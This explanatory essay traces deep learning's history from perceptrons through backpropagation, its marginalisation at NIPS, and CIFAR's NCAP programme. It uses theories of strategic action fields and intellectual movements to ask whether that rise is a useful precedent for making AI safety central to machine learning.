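# Deep learning's rise from minority approach to dominance, and what it suggests for AI safety

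## What does deep learning's rise have to do with AI safety?

Deep learning, the method behind chatbots, image generators and most other current AI systems, is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. Machine learning is the study of programs that improve at a task by fitting data rather than by following hand-written rules. A neural network is a model made of layers of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of each connection until the outputs fit the data.

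For much of the 1990s and 2000s, only a minority of machine learning researchers worked on neural networks. Most preferred methods such as support vector machines, which came with strong mathematical guarantees. In 2012, a neural network named AlexNet won an image recognition contest by a wide margin, and within a few years neural networks dominated the field.

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Researchers in AI safety want to change machine learning, the same field that deep learning changed. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) says that safety should be "a leading research priority" for machine learning. This would require changing the field's core, meaning the problems, methods and standards of success that leading conferences, employers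 and major training projects treat as central. Deep learning's rise is the nearest precedent for such a change because it happened in the same discipline, recently enough that many of the people who brought it about are still active.

Researchers do not fully agree on what counts as AI safety. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) says that AI safety and AI ethics (the study of how AI systems affect people and society) both took shape as fields from the mid-2010s, and that safety began with alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) proposes a wider definition, under which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. This definition includes work on biased algorithms, privacy and misinformation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many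 safety researchers would probably accept it, but in practice these researchers often treat such work as marginal and keep the label for catastrophic risks from future systems. The disagreement matters for the comparison with deep learning because neural network researchers shared a method, while safety researchers share at most a purpose.

### Incumbents, challengers and shocks

*Toward a General Theory of Strategic Action Fields* (Fligstein and McAdam, 2011) provides a sociological vocabulary for contests over who runs a discipline. It defines a field as an arena in which people and organisations compete for resources and standing while sharing some understanding of what is at stake, who holds power and which tactics are legitimate. Fields nest inside one another, so a laboratory, a university department and the whole of machine learning can each be one. Incumbents are members with disproportionate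 influence, and the field's rules reflect their interests and views. Challengers have little influence and a different view of how the field should work.

Challengers rarely revolt. Fligstein and McAdam compare their position to a prisoner's dilemma in which a successful challenge would serve them best, but a failed one could be disastrous, and in the meantime they depend on the existing order to survive. So most of them conform, accept what they can get and wait for the incumbents to look weak. A young researcher with an unfashionable method, who needs accepted papers and then a job, is in much the same position.

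Many fields also contain bodies that oversee the rules, such as trade associations or the agencies that accredit American universities. Fligstein and McAdam, in *The Gist of It*, the opening chapter of a 2012 book, call these internal governance units and argue that they usually protect the incumbents. The units relieve incumbents of running the field day to day, make its rules look natural (partly by publishing standardised information about it), and cultivate allies outside it. In machine learning, the nearest equivalents are the committees that select papers for conferences. A popular benchmark (a shared task, dataset and score for ranking competing methods) has a similar effect, because a single ranking makes one idea of progress look like the only one. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) argues that the field's reliance on benchmarks has discouraged work on anything but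 scaling.

On this theory, upheaval usually begins with a shock from outside the field. Newcomers who ignore the field's conventions may enter it, a change in a neighbouring field may redirect money or supplies, or a war or depression may unsettle many fields at once. For neural networks, the arrival of cheap, powerful chips designed for video games is an obvious candidate. A shock leads to upheaval only if somebody sees it as a threat or an opportunity, commands an organisation that can act on it, and then breaks the field's rules about acceptable practice. If others respond in kind, a period of open contention follows until the field reaches a settlement, a renewed agreement about rules and norms.

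Most settlements leave the incumbents in charge. The incumbents may grant concessions or bring a few challengers into their coalition, or a government may step in and restore order on its own terms. Sometimes the field splits into parts that no longer compete with each other. Fligstein and McAdam use the term "genuine transformation" only for cases in which power changes hands and the challengers' view becomes dominant. They think this is probably the rarest outcome of a crisis, and more likely with some combination of an unusually intense shock, defections among the incumbents or their outside allies, and near-unanimous opposition from the challengers. They also expect that a new order will need to bring resources to those who join, build on what already exists and lift burdens that the old order imposed. A safety requirement that slows a project or makes a model less capable does badly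 on the last of these, because it adds a burden.

Goldstone and Useem (2012), in *Putting Values and Institutions Back into the Theory of Strategic Action Fields*, object that Fligstein and McAdam's theory reduces social life to skilled actors competing for advantage. They argue that institutions keep their hold on people through norms, values and identities, and that Fligstein and McAdam neglect these entirely. That is too strong, since the 2011 article has a good deal on shared meanings and collective identity, and the book's opening chapter gives more weight to people's need for meaning and membership. But in both works meaning serves mostly as a way to win cooperation.

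Goldstone and Useem's better complaint is that the theory blurs two kinds of conflict. In routine competition, groups follow the rules while they try to move up. In a real challenge to the order, groups fight over the rules themselves. Fligstein and McAdam's example of a shock is a university cancer centre whose costs lead to cuts of about 3 percent at other campuses. Goldstone and Useem answer that organisations reallocate money like this every day.

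A researcher who proposes a more accurate way to classify images accepts the field's existing values, and AlexNet won on a score that its rivals were already trying to improve. Much of AI safety asks the field to change its values, for example by judging an accurate system to be bad if nobody can understand or control it. The conditions that let neural networks win on accuracy may therefore not be enough to change what the field values.

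Goldstone and Useem also argue that incumbents start change more often than challengers do. They cite Mikhail Gorbachev, who launched reforms in the Soviet Union well before any challenger had an impact. If that holds for science, safety researchers should worry less about taking over the field from outside and more about persuading the people who run it. Some already work beside those people: *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* lists Google and OpenAI as the employers of two of its four authors. A last criticism is that Fligstein and McAdam's propositions are too vague to test. That is fair, and it makes the theory much less useful for forecasting than for knowing what to look for in a history.

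### When intellectual movements succeed

A narrower theory deals with scholarship alone. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, study groups that pursue a research programme together against resistance from their colleagues. The resistance is part of the definition, since a programme that nobody opposes has no need of a movement. They offer four propositions:

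1. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status members of a field have complaints about its central tendencies.
2. It is more likely to succeed when it has access to key resources, such as research funding, jobs, rare equipment or data, and prestige.
3. It is more likely to succeed the more access it has to places where its members can meet, organise and recruit, such as laboratories, conferences, retreats and university departments.
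4. Its success depends on how well its members frame their ideas to fit the concerns of people already in the field.

Neural network researchers and AI safety researchers both fit parts of this pattern. A programme that the Canadian research funder CIFAR began in 2004 provided neural network researchers with some of their money and meetings. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, which describes a close-knit safety community with its own forums, forecasting platforms, prize competitions and jargon, and warns that its members may all come to think alike. Such closeness probably helps with recruiting and organising, but it may make framing harder, because people who mostly talk to each other can become worse at talking to anyone else.

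*Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), a blog essay on the philosophy of social science, argues that "general theory" is too grand a name for Frickel and Gross's list of four conditions. They generalise from case studies about what helps or hinders a movement, and only sketch how each factor works. That gap is serious for anyone hoping to apply the theory, because knowing that successful movements had money and jobs doesn't tell us whether the money brought acceptance or acceptance brought the money. Prestige is especially hard to treat as a cause, since a movement that has it has already partly succeeded.

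People concerned with AI safety took an interest in the theory early on. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organisation working on the risks of advanced AI, interviewed Scott Frickel, who had helped develop the theory. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Muehlhauser (2014) listed the four propositions and asked who outside sociology might use such results. AI did not come up in the interview. Frickel replied that, as a recipe for changing a scientific field, the theory was "still under development", but that its most obvious users would be academics who want to redirect research in their own discipline. He thought it might help scientists who believe that the best new ideas drive science, a belief he called largely mistaken. In his view, a new idea is necessary but not sufficient, and the ideas that win are those whose champions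 build networks and alliances.

Frickel's own example was the American debate over climate change, in which those who denied the problem organised first and blocked policy, although the scientists had better data. If organisation can do that for a false idea, then a movement's victory is weak evidence that it was right, and a well-organised safety movement could win influence for poor research as easily as for good. Frickel also cautioned that case studies, by design, do not yield general knowledge, and he hoped for explicitly comparative work instead. That caution applies here because deep learning's rise is a single case.

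### The argument from precedent

The hopeful reading of that case comes down to four premises:

1. Machine learning excluded neural network researchers from its core.
2. They won under conditions that a historian can identify.
3. Safety researchers are challengers of a comparable kind.
4. Safety researchers and their funders can create the same conditions.

If all four are true, money and effort spent creating those conditions should help move safety into the core of machine learning, but each of the four is open to doubt.

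A group that struggles to publish at the main conferences but holds secure professorships is far better off than one that also lacks such jobs. The more comfortable the neural network researchers were, the less real outsiders can learn from their story.

Identifying the conditions that let deep learning succeed is harder than it looks, because we already know the outcome. Neural networks turned out to work extremely well once computers were fast enough. Patient funding and a loyal community may have mattered a great deal, or they may only have kept the idea alive until the hardware caught up. To tell which, we would need to look at minority approaches that had champions and money and still failed. Frickel and Gross included failed movements among their cases for this reason.

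The difference over values is the largest problem with the comparison, but there are others. Fligstein and McAdam list a united opposition among the things that favour a transformation, and the people who worry about harm from AI are not united. *Studying People to Study AI* cites work by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who sort the ways ethics and safety researchers deal with one another into radical confrontation, disengagement, compartmentalised coexistence and critical bridging, of which only the last looks much like a coalition. Another difference is that neural network researchers could wait out two lean decades with little harm to anyone but themselves, whereas many safety researchers expect dangerous systems sooner than that.

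Some of the conditions can be created deliberately. A funder can pay for fellowships, workshops and professorships, and researchers can learn to frame their work better. But nobody inside a field can cause an outside shock. At most, challengers can prepare for one and explain what it means when it comes. How far this premise holds therefore depends on how much of deep learning's success came from things money can buy.

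### What would count as winning

"Changing the core of machine learning" can mean at least three different things, and the precedent bears on them unequally.

The most ambitious approach is to replace the field's methods. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes a new model for building AI systems, in which a machine must pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* he calls the phrase "making AI safe" a conceptual trap and asks for systems with formal mathematical guarantees that they will benefit people. Today's large neural networks have no such guarantees, so the field would have to change them deeply or build on something else. Deep learning is a precedent of sorts, because it also displaced a field's methods.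 But it did so by scoring higher on tests that the field already respected, and a proof of good behaviour would not raise a system's score on those tests.

A different aim is to add a standard that every method must meet, just as a bridge must carry its load whatever it is made of. Researchers would keep their neural networks but would also have to show, for example, that a system resists attack or does not deceive its users. Deep learning's rise is a poor guide to this kind of change, because the newcomers changed the field's methods but kept its main test, a better score. Adding a standard changes the rules, and Goldstone and Useem argue that the theory overlooks conflicts over rules. The standard might also come from outside, as when a government imposes conditions on a field in crisis.

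The most modest aim is for safety to become a respected subfield, with its own conference sessions, benchmarks and jobs. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, could serve as its agenda, since it breaks safety into problems ready for research: withstanding hazards, identifying them, steering systems and reducing the dangers of deployment. The paper also calls for safety to be a leading priority, which is more ambitious because people who work on other topics would have to change what they do. A subfield is easiest to achieve because it requires nothing of them, but it also offers the least protection, since a company can admire safety research, and even fund it, while training its most powerful systems without using the results.

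## How marginal were neural network researchers before 2012?

The argument from precedent starts from the claim that machine learning excluded neural network researchers from its core. Most of them gave up neural networks in the mid-1960s, as symbolic AI (the approach that represents knowledge as symbols and rules) took over. After a revival in the 1980s, they lost out again in the late 1990s to support vector machines and Bayesian methods. These two episodes differed greatly, and only the first came close to complete exclusion, although they are often treated as one long period of exclusion.

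### What a perceptron cannot compute

In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a Cornell researcher funded by the US Office of Naval Research, built the perceptron, a machine that learned to sort images. Its best-known version had 400 light sensors, 512 intermediate units and 8 output units. Training changed only the connections to the output units, so researchers call it a single-layer network. An output unit multiplies each incoming signal by the strength, or weight, of its connection, adds up the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. Rosenblatt showed that if some set of weights can perform a classification, his training procedure will find such a set after a finite number of corrections.

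For some tasks no such weights exist. The simplest is exclusive-or (XOR), in which a unit must switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Let the weights be *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*:

| First input | Second input | Required output | Condition on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ *t* |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | *a* > *t* |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | *b* > *t* |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *a* + *b* ≤ *t* |

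The middle two rows imply that *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*. The top row implies that *t* is not negative, so *a* + *b* is also greater than *t*, which contradicts the bottom row. Adding a unit between the inputs and the output, now called a hidden unit, solves the problem. It switches on only when both inputs are on, and then sends −2 to the output. If the input weights are 1 and the output's threshold is 0.5, one active input gives a total of 1, which is above the threshold, and two give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, which is below it.

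Perceptron researchers knew early on that single-layer networks could not compute some simple functions, such as XOR. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with many of the participants, cites a 1961 review that used XOR to illustrate the weakness and recommended extra layers as the most attractive cure. But nobody had a general procedure for training the hidden units in those layers. When a network gives a wrong answer, it is easy to correct the weights that lead straight to the output but hard to tell which hidden unit was at fault. Rosenblatt included this in his list of open problems in 1962.

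### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, of MIT's AI laboratory, published *Perceptrons* in 1969. They asked what a single-layer perceptron can compute if each intermediate unit receives signals from only a small part of the retina. Without this limit the question is trivial, because a single unit connected to the whole retina could compute the answer by itself.

Two of their results matter most here. A perceptron can tell whether the number of active points is odd or even (XOR is the two-point case) only if at least one of its units is connected to every point on the retina. It can tell whether a figure is in one piece only if some units have a number of connections that grows without limit as the retina grows. On a retina of 100 by 100 points, some units would have to cover many hundreds of points. An ordinary computer program does both jobs easily.

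The proof about figures, for units that each cover only a small disc, works like the XOR argument. It starts with a figure in two pieces. A small change at either the left or the right end would join the pieces, but both changes together would leave two pieces again. To classify the joined figures correctly, the units near each end must raise the total when that end changes. No unit covers both ends, so when both ends change, both groups raise the total and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as one piece.

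These theorems are sound, but they cover only single-layer machines with local connections. Minsky and Papert's claim about networks with several trained layers was an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they said that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that no perceptron enthusiast thought the simple machine was typical. He added that people cannot see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either, but this is a weak reply because people can count the dots.

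The book also came too late to drive most researchers out. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had already switched to adaptive filters, which use the same learning rule as its networks and worked well in antennas and telephone lines. A group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) ran out of money for its network, Minos, in about 1966 and turned to a robot built on symbolic methods. Of the three main American projects that Olazaran describes, only Rosenblatt's was still going in 1969, and Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971. But Minsky's criticisms had circulated for years before the book appeared, so they may have influenced the other two groups.

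In a 1996 article, Olazaran argues that the "official" history that later became standard, in which Minsky and Papert refuted neural networks and the field sensibly moved on, was a result of symbolic AI's growth into an institution with its own funding and authority. That history also served the institution, since Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, counted the absence of competing hypotheses as evidence for their own in 1976. Papert complained in 1988 that AI had treated *Perceptrons*, his book with Minsky, as a proof that neural nets were bad across the board, although by his account more than half of it was about what perceptrons could do.

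Olazaran pushes the point too far. His school of sociology holds that technical superiority is the outcome of a scientific controversy and therefore can't explain how the controversy ended, but his own interviews contain a good technical explanation. Widrow told him that the Stanford group had "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in training several layers. Researchers therefore had a sound reason to leave the field in 1965, though the official history encouraged people to believe, without good reason, that the problem would stay unsolved.

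### The revival through backpropagation

During the 1970s a few researchers kept working on neural networks. Most were closer to neuroscience and psychology than to AI, and a larger share of them than before were in Europe. Geoffrey Hinton, who later led the neural network revival, was then a doctoral student at Edinburgh. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, he agreed that neural networks and AI were opposing camps at the time. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, that neural networks had vanished from AI textbooks by the 1980s.

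Interest in neural networks revived with backpropagation, a method for training hidden units that David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams presented in *Nature* in 1986. Training starts from random weights. The network receives an example, such as an image of a handwritten digit, and each layer computes its values from those of the previous layer until the last layer produces an answer. A formula then measures how far the answer is from the correct one.

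The algorithm then works backwards. For each output unit, it calculates how much the error would change if that unit's value rose slightly. A hidden unit affects the error only through the units it feeds, so its effect is the sum of theirs, each multiplied by the weight of the connection and by how steeply the receiving unit responds to its input. This is the chain rule of calculus, and it requires units that respond smoothly, because the perceptron's all-or-nothing units have no useful slope. Repeating the calculation layer by layer gives the effect of every weight on the error. The algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process over thousands of examples or more.

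Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularized backpropagation but did not discover the basic idea, as Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* notes. Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher, wrote in Communications of the ACM in 2017 that Paul Werbos and others had noted the algorithm earlier. Malik attributes the greater impact of the Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams paper to cognitive scientists' interest at the time in knowledge spread across many units, as opposed to symbols.

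Yann LeCun spent a year with Hinton in Toronto and moved in 1988 to Bell Labs, where researchers used US Postal Service data to train networks to read digits. In 1996 the company NCR built the technology into its cheque-reading machines. Widrow returned as a leading member of the new community, which also revived his learning rule. Haigh notes that the revival happened largely outside the elite AI centres at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and that by the mid-1990s computer scientists saw neural networks as new and exciting. The main AI textbook of the period covered them in one of its 27 chapters.

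### Why other methods pulled ahead

In the 1990s, neural networks competed with other methods that learn from examples, such as the support vector machine (SVM), rather than with the symbolic methods of the 1960s. In its simplest form, an SVM looks for the boundary that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. A function called a kernel, which compares pairs of examples, lets it draw curved boundaries. Training an SVM means minimising a convex function, which is shaped like a bowl and so has a single lowest value that a standard procedure will reach. Theorists could also prove limits on how many mistakes an SVM would make on new examples.

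Neural networks were hard to train. Training could stop at weights that no small change would improve, even when much better weights existed. Results depended on the starting weights, the size of each step and the researcher's skill. Networks with many layers, which should have been the most powerful, were especially difficult. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt (2003) wrote in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* that research had slowed because people thought good training took "arcane black magic". Collections of labelled images were also too small, with only tens of thousands of examples, and a network with many weights can fit a small training set perfectly and still fail on new cases.

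Bayesian networks, which Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s, appealed to researchers for other reasons. They represent beliefs as linked probabilities and update them as evidence arrives, so a user can trace how a system reached its conclusion. Haigh quotes Stuart Russell's view that leading researchers from both the logical and the neural network camps switched to probabilistic methods within a few years. If Russell is right, neural networks declined partly because some researchers chose to leave for methods they liked better.

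Hinton attributes the decline of neural networks to the strengths of competing methods as well as to prejudice. In an interview quoted in Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning*, he says that other methods of the 1990s were easier for a novice to apply and did as well or better on many problems. In a later talk, LeCun (2009) called the kernel machine, the family that includes SVMs, the most common architecture in machine learning.

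Neural networks did do well on some tasks. On MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits, the best earlier results that Simard and colleagues list were 0.6 percent error for an SVM and 0.7 percent for a neural network. Their own network reached 0.4 percent, which they believed was the best result to date. This did little for the reputation of neural networks in computer vision, where, Malik recalls, researchers considered MNIST a toy. In slides for a 2008 workshop, LeCun claimed success for this kind of network in handwriting, face detection, and object recognition with few classes and plenty of training data, but vision researchers wanted to recognise many kinds of object from few examples.

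### The evidence of exclusion

The best-known story is about the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS, now NeurIPS), which began in 1987 and became one of the most prestigious in machine learning. Malik remembers an inside joke that having "neural networks" in a paper's title predicted its rejection. According to Simard and colleagues, the organisers pointed out in 2000 that the phrase correlated negatively with acceptance, while support vector machines, Bayesian networks and variational methods (techniques for approximating difficult probability calculations) correlated positively.

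The correlation between the phrase and rejection is good evidence that neural networks were out of fashion at NIPS, but weaker evidence of bias. It would also appear if the best researchers had moved to other topics, or if papers using the phrase tended to be routine applications. NIPS rejected most papers anyway, accepting 197 of 650 submissions in 2001 according to Paper Copilot, a website that tracks conference statistics. Showing bias would require comparing papers of equal quality.

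In the 2017 reissue of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton also recall that the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and collaborators at about the time of AlexNet's victory. By their account, the reviewers objected that the paper used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The three were allies of LeCun, and the reviewers may have had other complaints. But the reported objection had nothing to do with accuracy. Many vision researchers thought that a good system should embody a person's understanding of the task. Neural network researchers therefore did face some conflict over what made a vision system good, though a high enough score could still settle it.

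Malik, one of the sceptics, gives a plainer explanation. He says that the "true believers", among them Hinton, LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Jürgen Schmidhuber, put much of their effort into learning from unlabelled data, which brought little success on the benchmarks the field cared about. The two accounts are compatible, because weak benchmark results gave reviewers a reason for doubt, and that doubt then made them less generous towards good papers.

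Ilya Sutskever, a former student of Hinton's, told Toronto Life that the lab had about ten students in the early 2000s, when jobs and research funding in AI were scarce. "We were outsiders," he said, adding that they also felt special. Tomi Poutanen, another former student, recalls in an article for the bank TD that he was "warned repeatedly" when he wanted to study neural networks. People tell such stories more readily after they have succeeded, and we rarely hear from students who heeded the warnings and worked on SVMs instead. Still, these accounts and the NIPS correlation are both consistent with pressure against neural network research, which students choosing a thesis topic would have felt more than professors did.

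The leaders of the movement, meanwhile, held positions that few outsiders get. LeCun was a programme chair of the main computer vision conference in 2006, six years before it turned down his paper. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998), by LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, set out their approach at length in a leading engineering journal, the *Proceedings of the IEEE*. In 2012 LeCun, Hinton and Andrew Ng of Stanford organised a summer school on deep learning at IPAM, a mathematics institute at the University of California, Los Angeles, and LeCun also sat on the institute's advisory board, according to IPAM's *LeCun Cited in NYT Article on Machine Learning* (2012).

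Neural networks gained acceptance in speech recognition earlier than in vision. In an interview with the University of Edinburgh, Hinton says that in 2009 two of his students narrowly beat the established technology on one component of a speech recogniser, and that Google had turned the method into a product by 2012. By then, neural network researchers were no longer marginal in speech recognition, an important part of the field.

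### A study that seems to say the opposite

The largest body of evidence suggests that neural network researchers were less marginal than they remember. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) uses publications from Web of Science, an index of academic literature, to compare how many connectionist (neural network) and symbolic publications later authors cited in each period. The full French text, *La revanche des neurones*, concludes that connectionist work became clearly dominant again from the mid-1990s, just when Hinton's circle remembers losing. It nonetheless describes deep learning as an approach that the scientific community had long marginalised.

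The search terms used to build the connectionist collection explain most of the apparent conflict. Its 106,278 publications include anything on the subject of an "artificial neural network", a "perceptron" or "backprop", among other terms. An engineer's paper that used a standard network to forecast electricity demand counts as much as a theorist's paper that introduced a new one. Neural networks became an everyday tool in many disciplines during the 1990s, but this widespread use earned little respect from machine learning specialists.

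The choice of comparison matters even more. The study built its symbolic collection of 65,522 publications by searching for terms such as "expert system", "logic programming" and "Prolog" (a programming language). Neither collection's search terms included support vector machines or Bayesian networks. The study therefore shows that neural networks overtook symbolic AI, which was declining anyway. Haigh reports that attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its peak in 1986 and reached its lowest point around 1999. The ratio of neural to symbolic work could rise because of that decline alone. It does not measure how neural networks fared against the methods that were displacing them at NIPS.

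NIPS's small size explains the rest. It accepted only about 1,300 papers from 1999 to 2005, by Paper Copilot's figures. Even if it had rejected every neural network paper, a graph based on more than 100,000 publications would have barely changed. Yet papers at NIPS and the top vision conferences mattered greatly to the people who hired and promoted machine learning researchers. Neural networks could therefore be the more common subject in the literature as a whole while being unfashionable at the few venues that conferred status.

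### Were they short of money?

Two accounts of Rosenblatt's funding in the 1960s conflict on the amounts, but both describe a researcher who ran out of support. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at ONR, told Olazaran that its grants were around $40,000 to $50,000, while the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Pentagon body that backed symbolic AI, could spend hundreds of thousands or even millions. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before Minsky and Papert's book. A Cornell colleague remembered Rosenblatt's projects receiving hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in total, which "melted like summer snow" after Congress told the Pentagon to fund only research with direct military relevance.

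Perceptron research might have declined even with more money. Marshall Yovits, who had managed Rosenblatt's funding at the Office of Naval Research, thought a large machine would have been pointless with the technology of the time. Symbolic AI also lost funding, including much of the money for robotics in the 1970s.

The evidence that neural network researchers lacked funding in the 1990s and 2000s is much weaker. Sutskever recalls scarce funding for AI research in general, and Haigh likewise says that grants became harder to get across AI once it fell out of fashion. The available details about the leading researchers suggest that they had modest but real support. Hinton says on CIFAR's website that he moved to Canada in 1987 partly because CIFAR offered him a fellowship. Toronto Global, a body that promotes the region to investors, says that Canada increased its funding for computer science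 and AI in the early 2000s. LeCun's web page lists his laboratory as one of eight participants in a robotics programme that the US government funded. The recollections don't show that these researchers' grant applications failed more often than comparable ones on SVMs, which one would want to see before calling the researchers "funding-starved".

### Who was excluded, from what, and when

Between about 1966 and the early 1980s, American neural network researchers had almost no place in AI. They lacked large grants, posts at the main centres and a presence in textbooks, and those who continued mostly worked under the name of another discipline. Neural networks did not become dominant at the end of this period, though it would have been a remarkable precedent for outsiders if they had.

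Neural network researchers had an easier time from the late 1990s to 2012, the period that did end in their victory. The senior ones had university posts, students, journals that would publish them and some public funding. But they could not easily get papers into a few conferences, so they lacked the power to set research fashions and place their students. Machine learning excluded them from its core only in this limited sense. In Fligstein and McAdam's terms, they were challengers with a secure base inside the field. Junior researchers suffered most, because a string of rejections is usually more damaging to a doctoral student looking for a first job than to a professor with a secure one.

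## What did CIFAR's programme contribute?

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which opened in 1982, brings together researchers from different universities and disciplines to work on long-term questions. Governments, companies, foundations and private donors fund it. CIFAR paid for only a small part of the research on neural networks, and they would probably have become dominant without its programme, though perhaps a few years later. Many accounts of deep learning give CIFAR more credit, for keeping the research alive until computers were powerful enough. If they are right, a patient funder with a modest budget can change a discipline.

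### Bringing Hinton to Canada

CIFAR's first programme, Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Society, began in 1983. Hinton joined it as a fellow in 1987, when he moved from Carnegie Mellon University to the University of Toronto. CIFAR's anniversary timeline, *It’s only impossible until it’s not*, places him in the programme's first cohort in 1983, but Hinton and other CIFAR pages give 1987.

In the account already mentioned, Hinton described the fellowship as part of the reason for the move, but Canadian Healthcare Technology (2019) quotes him as saying he would "never have moved here" without CIFAR. That remark appeared in a report on Ontario's decision to stop paying CIFAR C$4 million a year, when any friend of the institute had reason to put the case strongly. Onstad (2018), in *Mr. Robot*, a profile for Toronto Life, adds political and family reasons. Hinton objected to American policy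 in Central America and to the Department of Defense's role in funding AI. He and his wife were also planning to adopt children from South America, and did not want to raise them in a country involved in a conflict there. CIFAR made it possible to leave by offering a decent salary and academic freedom.

CIFAR was not Hinton's only backer. *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024) names the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC), which funds university research across Canada, as another source of support. According to CIFAR's *Geoffrey Hinton*, he was in London from 1998 to 2001 setting up the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, named after the charitable foundation that paid for it. He therefore had other support for neural network research in the years just before CIFAR's second AI programme.

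### A programme about brains as well as machines

In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded CIFAR to start Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception (NCAP), now called Learning in Machines and Brains. Mel Silverman, a physician who advised CIFAR on which programmes to approve, met about 15 of the researchers at a Vancouver hotel. He had no stake in computer science's disputes and noticed that the group fell silent when Hinton spoke. Hinton led the programme for ten years.

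According to Sandusky, NCAP's proposal was to learn how the brain interprets what it sees and to use the answers to build machines that learn as people do. Early members included Bengio, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, who all became leading figures in deep learning, as well as Sebastian Seung, Max Welling, Richard Zemel and Brendan Frey. CIFAR's *Our Story* also mentions neuroscientists, biologists, physicists, psychologists and electrical engineers.

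Members stayed at their own universities. Each CIFAR programme typically holds two or three meetings a year and runs for at least five years, after which outside researchers review it, according to an evaluation by ISED (2017), the Canadian government department that funds CIFAR. NCAP's members also met privately just before the annual NIPS conference, when many of them were travelling there anyway. At these meetings they could show unfinished work to people who already believed neural networks were worth studying.

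CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains* dates the programme's first renewal to 2008. The renewal is better evidence of patience than the original decision to fund the programme, because neural networks still had few strong results on the benchmarks that computer vision researchers cared about. A funder that judged the programme by those benchmarks might well have stopped funding it.

The programme also trained newcomers. The organisers chose 28 participants by competition for its first summer school, a week in Toronto in 2005. Hinton had run a similar school for connectionists in the 1980s. The 2007 schedule, in the University of Toronto's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2007), covered a wide range of subjects. Hinton gave tutorials on training deep networks, Bengio spoke on "Deep Architectures for Baby AI", and other speakers covered biological vision, illusions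 of lightness, and what happens when each eye sees a different image.

Since 2005 the school has produced more than 2,700 alumni, by Sandusky's count. Most of them must have attended after 2012, when deep learning was already fashionable, so the total is a poor measure of how much the school contributed to deep learning's rise. The first few classes matter more, because a student who had met 27 others with the same interest, and several of the field's senior researchers, would have found it easier to ignore warnings about career prospects.

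### What about a million dollars a year could buy

Some published estimates put NCAP's budget at about C$1 million a year and others at about C$10 million. There appears to be no official figure for its early years, but official figures for CIFAR as a whole make the larger estimate very unlikely. Industry Canada's *Evaluation of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research* (2013) reports that a federal grant of C$25 million supplied about a third of CIFAR's revenue over the five years to 2011–12, which implies total revenue of roughly C$15 million a year. A budget of C$10 million for NCAP would have used two-thirds of that, leaving little for CIFAR's other programmes, on subjects from child development to quantum materials.

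Later spending figures support this. ISED (2022), a second government evaluation, shows that NCAP's successor spent about C$0.8 million in 2016 and C$1.25 million in 2019. A proportional share of the costs common to CIFAR's programmes would add roughly a third. These figures date from after deep learning had succeeded, so NCAP is unlikely to have cost much more when it was obscure. The C$10 million estimate may come from a mistake, since Silverman is reported to have secured about that sum for the whole of the first ten years.

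C$1 million spread over 20 members comes to C$50,000 each, which is useful but not enough to run a laboratory. According to ISED's later evaluation, CIFAR mainly pays for bringing researchers together, while the national research councils pay for most of the research, including salaries and equipment. The councils' combined budget in 2020–21 was about 100 times CIFAR's. Of the 58 researchers at Canadian institutions who answered a survey question about council funding, 51 also received it.

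CIFAR did pay for some people's time. Its advertisement *For those interested in deep learning research and in a post-doc, submission* offered a junior fellowship in NCAP, starting in July 2013, to a researcher who would also hold a university appointment. The money could also cover small datasets, because labelling photographs requires some student wages but no expensive machinery. In 2009 Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Hinton released CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small labelled colour photographs that became a standard test for image recognition.

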